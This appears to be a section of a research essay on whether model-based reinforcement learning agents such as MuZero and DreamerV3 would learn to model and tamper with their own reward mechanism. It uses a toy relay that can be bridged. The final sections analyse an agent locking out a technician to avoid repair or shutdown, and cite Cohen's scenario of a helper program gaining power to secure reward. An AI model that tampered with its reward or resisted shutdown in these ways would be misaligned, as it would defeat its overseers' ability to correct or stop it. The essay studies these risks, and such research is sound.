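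Ten training runs for each combination of the five rows and three losses would produce 150 models. Lu and colleagues needed up to 4.5 hours on one graphics card to train DreamerV3 on one Atari game. At that rate, the experiment would take about four weeks on one card, and somewhat longer with MuZero's search.

An experimenter could run a smaller test without a new environment by replaying a Minecraft episode in which DreamerV3 picks up its first log, but with the log entry in its milestone vector set to 1 from the start. If the model's predicted reward for the log fell from 1 to about 0, that would be direct evidence of grade 3 for one part of an evaluator's state.

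## When training would put the process into the model, and what planning does with it

The training objectives and the experiments suggest five conditions. If all five hold for a link in the reward-providing process, MuZero's and Dreamer's losses both favour a model that reaches grade 4 for that link. The relay can stand for any such link.

1. The relay's condition varies in the training data. Both value-equivalent and reconstruction-based models need this. If the condition never changes, the weights absorb it.
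2. The agent's actions change the relay, and the data include examples. Both kinds of model need this to predict what "bridge" does. If only a technician ever bridges the relay, either kind can reach grade 3, but no simulated action leads from an intact relay to a bridged one.
3. Rewards or values in the data depend on the relay. Without this, training doesn't favour any variable for the relay in a value-equivalent model. A reconstruction-based model can represent a visible relay anyway, but it needs this condition to connect the relay with reward.
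4. Evidence of the relay's condition reaches the model through the observations, through past rewards as an input, or through a memory of the agent's own actions. Both kinds of model need this. A visible relay also gives the reconstruction-based model an additional training signal.
5. The latent state has room for the relay. This applies to both kinds of model, but the competition for room differs. In a value-equivalent model, the relay competes with other things that affect reward, value and the search's choices. In a reconstruction-based model, it competes with everything that changes in the picture.

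Suppose, as an extreme case, that the latent state can hold only one yes-or-no variable. MuZero's model predicts reward before the box's new position is known, so the relay's condition is the most useful thing to store. Now suppose a reconstruction-based model is trained on images in which a 10-by-10-pixel box is in place 60 per cent of the time and a 2-by-2-pixel lamp is lit half the time. With full contrast, leaving out the box adds 36 to the reconstruction loss per image, while leaving out the lamp adds 1.5, so the model will use its single variable for the box.

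The conditions on variation and on the agent's actions often start to hold at the same time. Before the agent first bridges the relay, the buffer may contain neither a bridged relay nor an example of the action that bridges it. Once the agent bridges it by accident, the buffer contains both, and the rewards that follow make the agent more likely to bridge it again. The code that reads an Atari score meets neither of these conditions, while Minecraft's record of collected items meets all five conditions.

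Even when all five conditions hold, a trained network can fail to represent the process, as the models that left out the ball in Pong did. According to two well-known arguments, however, a sufficiently capable agent must have a model of its environment, or of where its reward comes from, whatever its training objective.

### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that one can recover a model of a sufficiently general agent's environment by watching which actions the agent chooses. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. Its goal is either a sequence of at most $n$ subgoals, such as "put the box in place, then remove it",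 or a choice between several such sequences.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For $n > 1$,

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

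The proof works by offering the agent bets. An experimenter could ask it to work ten times from the same starting state and put the box in place either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two. The true chance of success is 0.6, so the probability of five or fewer successes is 0.37, and that of six or fewer is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than $r$" up to $r = 5$ and switches at $r = 6$, which shows that it succeeds about six times in ten. With goals of up to 101 subgoals and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound guarantees an estimate within 0.073 of the true 0.6.

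Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even though their agent failed completely at some goals. The agent had learned from random actions, so its data contained examples of what every action does.

The relay example as it stands breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Bridging is permanent, so the agent can't get back to an intact relay and try again. Bridging an intact relay ten times is therefore impossible, and the agent's response to that goal reveals nothing. A goal with one attempt could still reveal which outcome the agent treats as more likely. But the theorem gets its precision from repeated trials, which aren't available for any change to the reward process that the agent can make only once.

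Suppose a fourth action repairs the relay. The theorem then applies, and because bridging always succeeds, $P$ is 1 and the bound is 0. The choices of any agent that meets the assumptions therefore reveal the effect of "bridge" exactly. But the assumptions require the agent to succeed at goals that refer to the relay, such as "bridge the relay, then repair it". The proof uses only a small set of goals to recover a given transition, but those goals refer to that transition.

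If every goal concerns the box, the theorem doesn't cover the relay. The relay has no effect on the box, so an agent could achieve these goals as well as possible and behave identically whether the relay is intact or bridged. Nobody could then recover the effect of bridging from its choices. If some goals concern the received reward, the theorem does cover the relay. The relay must be bridged for an agent to collect ten rewards in a row while waiting, so an agent competent at that goal must treat "bridge" as the way to achieve it.

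The theorem also allows gaps that are large relative to the probability of a rare event. If a worn relay fails on one step in a thousand, the bound for the same agent is 0.0047, almost five times the probability of failure. The agent could meet every requirement even if its choices showed no sign that relays fail. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

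The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not apply when the cabinet is closed. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to hidden states and to agents that choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The goals still refer to the true state, so somebody has to open the cabinet to judge success. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. His proof also assumes that delay is not penalized, since it uses a policy that wanders at random until it reaches the right state. He warns that the result might be false if delay is penalized, as it is under discounting.

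*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) connects hidden states with memory. Its agents bet on future observations, and an agent that stores two histories identically loses some of its bets if the histories have different futures. In the cabinet version of the relay example, a history with "bridge" and one without lead to different rewards for waiting. Bets on those rewards would force the agent to remember the action, while bets on the box would not. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a related question about an agent that moves between environments without being told which one it is in, and so has to keep anything it learns about the current one in memory.

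MuZero and the standard version of Dreamer learn to maximize one reward per task, which is a much weaker test than a large family of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information an optimal policy for a single reward provides about its environment. They assume that nothing is known beforehand about the transition probabilities and that the reward depends only on the state. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, an optimal policy without randomness or memory then provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits. The relay example has four states and three actions, so an environment of that size gives $4 \log_2 3$, or about 6.3 bits. This is enough to identify one policy out of 81, but the environment has 36 transition probabilities, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1.

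These results concern information in the policy, and a MuZero agent's latent state may contain more information than its choices reveal. But the results give no general reason to expect an agent that is good at one game to contain a model of the relay.

#### When the mechanism itself changes

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) bears more directly on reward mechanisms. It concerns an agent that keeps performing well when somebody alters parts of the environment. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control its utility despite such changes, the agent must have learned what directly affects utility, what affects those causes, and so on.

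The chain runs through the relay, the scale or the human rater if utility means the received reward, but it excludes the scale if utility means the number of cans in the bin. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect a model of the reward mechanism only in agents that have to obtain received reward across many changes to that mechanism. MuZero and Dreamer normally train in environments without such changes.

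Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to altered environments than to achieve many goals in a fixed one. Their reason applies to the lamp on the relay, because bridging the relay and lighting the lamp happen in the same step, so the transition probabilities are the same whichever causes the other. An agent could therefore achieve every combination of goals in the original environment and still be wrong about what happens when somebody unscrews the bulb.

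### Agents that face new tasks

Cohen begins his argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* by imagining an agent that keeps landing in unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. It can't know in advance what earns reward, so to do well in the later rounds, it has to notice which events come with reward in the early ones, form hypotheses about the cause and test them. Cohen asks how else anyone could describe competent play in the first round.

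His critics answer that people manage this without any hypothesis about reward. A person begins a new game with expectations about what counts as success and how to make progress, then revises them to fit the game. Cohen replies that the two descriptions describe the same behaviour. Reward is the measure of success here, so an agent is deliberately optimizing reward if it takes reward as evidence of success, experiments to find out what produces it and then does that. He adds that an agent that has found this strategy useful in new games would at least consider it elsewhere.

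Other critics accept that an advanced agent would form hypotheses about reward, but deny that it would act on them. A monk may conclude that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because he knows it would change what he cares about. Someone who plays for a high score may not want one that comes from cheating. Defenders of the argument reply that the agent's deeper motives don't matter if it is trying to maximize reward, just as we don't need to know why a man is trying to break into the White House to predict what will happen to him. This reply works only if the agent pursues reward from every source, including cheating, and these critics doubt that it would.

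What a world model contains depends more on which hypotheses the agent must distinguish to master the new games. Suppose each game contains eight kinds of object, one of which earns reward. An agent can master every game with eight hypotheses, one for each kind of object. As long as the program that registers the reward works the same way in every game, the agent doesn't need a hypothesis about that program.

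Adding games with a bridged relay doesn't necessarily make the agent model the relay. A bridged relay gives reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that attributes the reward to the red object receives as much as one that has identified the relay. But an agent that considers the relay can get more reward than one that considers only objects in games where it can bridge the relay itself. The new-task argument therefore requires the agent to model the mechanism only if some of the tasks let it get more reward by changing the mechanism.

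The argument also fits RL², which takes past rewards as input, better than the published versions of MuZero and Dreamer, because the agent in Cohen's example has to learn from its rewards within 50 rounds. Cohen accepts that an agent that only has to win at chess could earn superhuman rewards just by trying to win. But he is confident about agents far more advanced than present ones. Even in an estimate that he deliberately tilts towards optimism, he gives only a 10 per cent chance that at least one in twenty of them would fail to generate hypotheses as well as a human does.

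### Planning at each grade

Suppose a planner chooses actions using a model that has reached some grade for the relay. The table assumes that the relay starts intact, the discount factor is 0.9, and the model at grades 1 to 3 predicts the same rewards for "bridge" as for "wait".

| Grade for the relay | Predicted rewards for "bridge, wait, wait" | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts reward on familiar data | 0, 0, 0 | Works, for a return of 6 |
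| 2: also has a variable that tracks the relay | 0, 0, 0, even if the simulated lamp lights | Works, for a return of 6 |
| 3: also uses that variable to predict reward | 0, 0, 0 from an intact relay | Works, but can stop if somebody else bridges the relay |
| 4: also predicts how actions change the relay | 0, 1, 1 | Bridges, for a return of 9 |

A planner at grade 1 can't plan to bridge the relay, because the relay never changes in its simulated futures, though it may still bridge it by accident. At grade 3, it can exploit a fault it finds, but it still has no plan that causes the fault. For example, if work used a little energy, the planner would stop doing it once the relay was bridged.

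Cohen reaches a similar conclusion about designs in which people give the agent a known reward function. Such an agent doesn't need to model the function, and if it doesn't model how its actions could change the function, it won't try to change it. He therefore calls this form of tampering a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model. His own argument is about agents that must learn where their reward comes from.

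An agent can also tamper without planning to, as the one that carried reward blocks around may have done. Grade 4 adds the ability to choose an action because of its predicted effect on the mechanism, even in situations where the agent has never tried it.

#### How far ahead the planner has to look

MuZero in Atari and DreamerV3 both use a discount factor of 0.997. In the relay example, this makes permanent work worth 200 and immediate bridging worth about 332. Bridging would be worthwhile even if it took as many as 170 steps without reward, compared with four at a discount factor of 0.9.

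The systems simulate far fewer steps than that. Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero's model on five simulated steps at a time, and Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer simulates 15. Suppose tampering takes $k$ steps without reward and then yields a reward of 1 per step. Ignoring discounting, it yields $H - k$ over a window of $H$ steps, while working yields an average of $0.6H$, so tampering yields more only if $k$ is less than $0.4H$. Predicted rewards alone would therefore favour tampering that takes one step in a five-step window, or up to five steps in a 15-step window.

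If tampering takes longer than the planning window, planning will favor it only if the value estimate at the end of the window is higher for half-finished tampering than for ordinary work. A value network can learn this from records in which the agent completed the tampering, or by passing values back through many overlapping imagined sequences, as Dreamer's critic can. In either case, the same model has to be right about each step.

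MuZero's search can look more than five steps ahead, but it runs only 50 simulations per move in Atari. With the relay example's three actions, there are 39 action sequences of up to three steps, so the search could try them all. With 18 joystick actions, there are 342 sequences of up to two steps, so the search depends on the policy network's predictions, which keep it near familiar actions.

### Whether search pursues reward itself

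A planner that pursued something other than reward could model the relay perfectly and still not tamper with it. Researchers disagree about whether tree search with a learned value network pursues reward, and their debate has mainly been about AlphaZero.

One side holds that training a value network on reward and then searching with it doesn't make the whole system aim at reward. The network may have learned to value something that accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces, and search would then steer towards positions with that feature. This side accepts that a system pursues reward if most of its strength comes from explicit search on reward itself, as with AIXI or a calculation that works backwards from every possible end of the game, but doesn't think AlphaZero is such a system.

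The other side replies that search corrects the network. If the program expands the tree far enough, it reaches real wins and losses, and errors in the network's estimates no longer matter. On this view, the network is a cache that saves the program from repeating the search. Defenders of this view point out that such programs give up pieces or territory when ahead to make a win more certain, and take large risks when behind. This makes sense for a program that receives credit only for the result.

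The relay example allows for both positions. Suppose a planner's model is right about the relay, but its value network, trained only on records of working, gives every state a value of 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, a search two steps deep scores bridging at $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 \times 6 = 5.76$ and working at 6, so the network's mistaken estimate leads the planner to work. Searching one step deeper raises the score for bridging to $0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \times 6 \approx 6.08$, and the planner bridges. The disagreement is largely about how much of a given system's behaviour comes from search and how much from the network's estimates. Hamrick and colleagues found that trained MuZero agents kept most of their score without search, which suggests that the network can account for most of an agent's performance when it chooses an action, although search had helped to train that network.

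Neither side's position settles whether the model contains the relay. AlphaZero searches with the real rules of the game, so a win in its tree is a win under those rules. The tree has no branch in which a player changes the program that counts the stones, so even unlimited search would find the best play under those rules but no plan that involves tampering.

MuZero's search likewise converges on whatever its learned model predicts. If the model treats "bridge" as a wasted step, the search values bridging once and then returning to work at $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, however deep it goes. So even if search always maximizes predicted reward, the agent keeps working unless its model includes the effect of bridging. If search instead maximizes something that accompanied reward in the past, the agent might never use the relay, even if the model represents it in full detail. Planned tampering therefore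 requires both a model of the mechanism and a planner that acts on predicted reward.

### Protecting the source of reward

If Cohen and colleagues are right, an agent would also stop anyone from undoing its tampering. The agent can plan this only if its model includes the people or events that threaten the source of reward, and how its actions would affect them.

Suppose the relay example also includes a technician, who opens the cabinet with probability 0.1 on each step that starts with the relay bridged. In one version, the technician repairs the relay, and the agent can bridge it again. In another, the technician switches the agent off, and it receives no further reward. The agent also has an action, "lock", which keeps the technician out from that step onwards. The relay is already bridged by then, so locking doesn't interrupt the rewards.

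| What the technician does | Always work | Bridge without locking | Bridge, then lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Repairs the relay | 6 | 8.26 | 9 |
| Switches the agent off | 6 | 4.74 | 9 |

The value of bridging without locking is $\gamma/((1-\gamma)(1+\gamma q))$ if the technician repairs the relay and $\gamma/(1-\gamma(1-q))$ if the technician switches the agent off, where $q$ is the chance of an inspection. In the second case, it is worse than working when $q$ is above about 5.6 per cent.

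An agent whose model reaches grade 4 for the relay but leaves out the technician would bridge the relay, expecting a return of 9. In the switch-off version, it would get an average of 4.74, less than it would get from honest work. If its model included the technician but not the effect of "lock", it would keep working. Only a model with the relay, the technician and the lock would lead it to bridge the relay and then protect it. The grades apply separately to the relay, the technician and the lock.

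A short planning horizon can remove the incentives both to lock and to bridge. Cohen and colleagues discuss this myopia as one way to avoid the problem, but also raise concerns about it.

Cohen's own examples of protection require a far larger model. He suggests that the agent might arrange for a helper program to gain power and secure the original agent's reward. Turning off the original agent would then be too late. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* also states that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would compete with people for resources such as energy. Such plans depend on predictions about operators, computers and electricity supplies, which an agent doesn't need in order to bridge a relay once.

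Either kind of model could learn about a simple threat through training. If the technician ends an episode by switching the agent off, DreamerV3's continuation predictor can learn that a lit lamp makes an ending more likely, and MuZero can learn lower values for states with a lit lamp. Both need records of this happening. A simulator can supply them because the designers restart the agent after every episode. An agent that operates only once in the real world can't learn from experiencing its own permanent shutdown, so its model would have to learn about it from other data, such as recordings of what happened to other machines.
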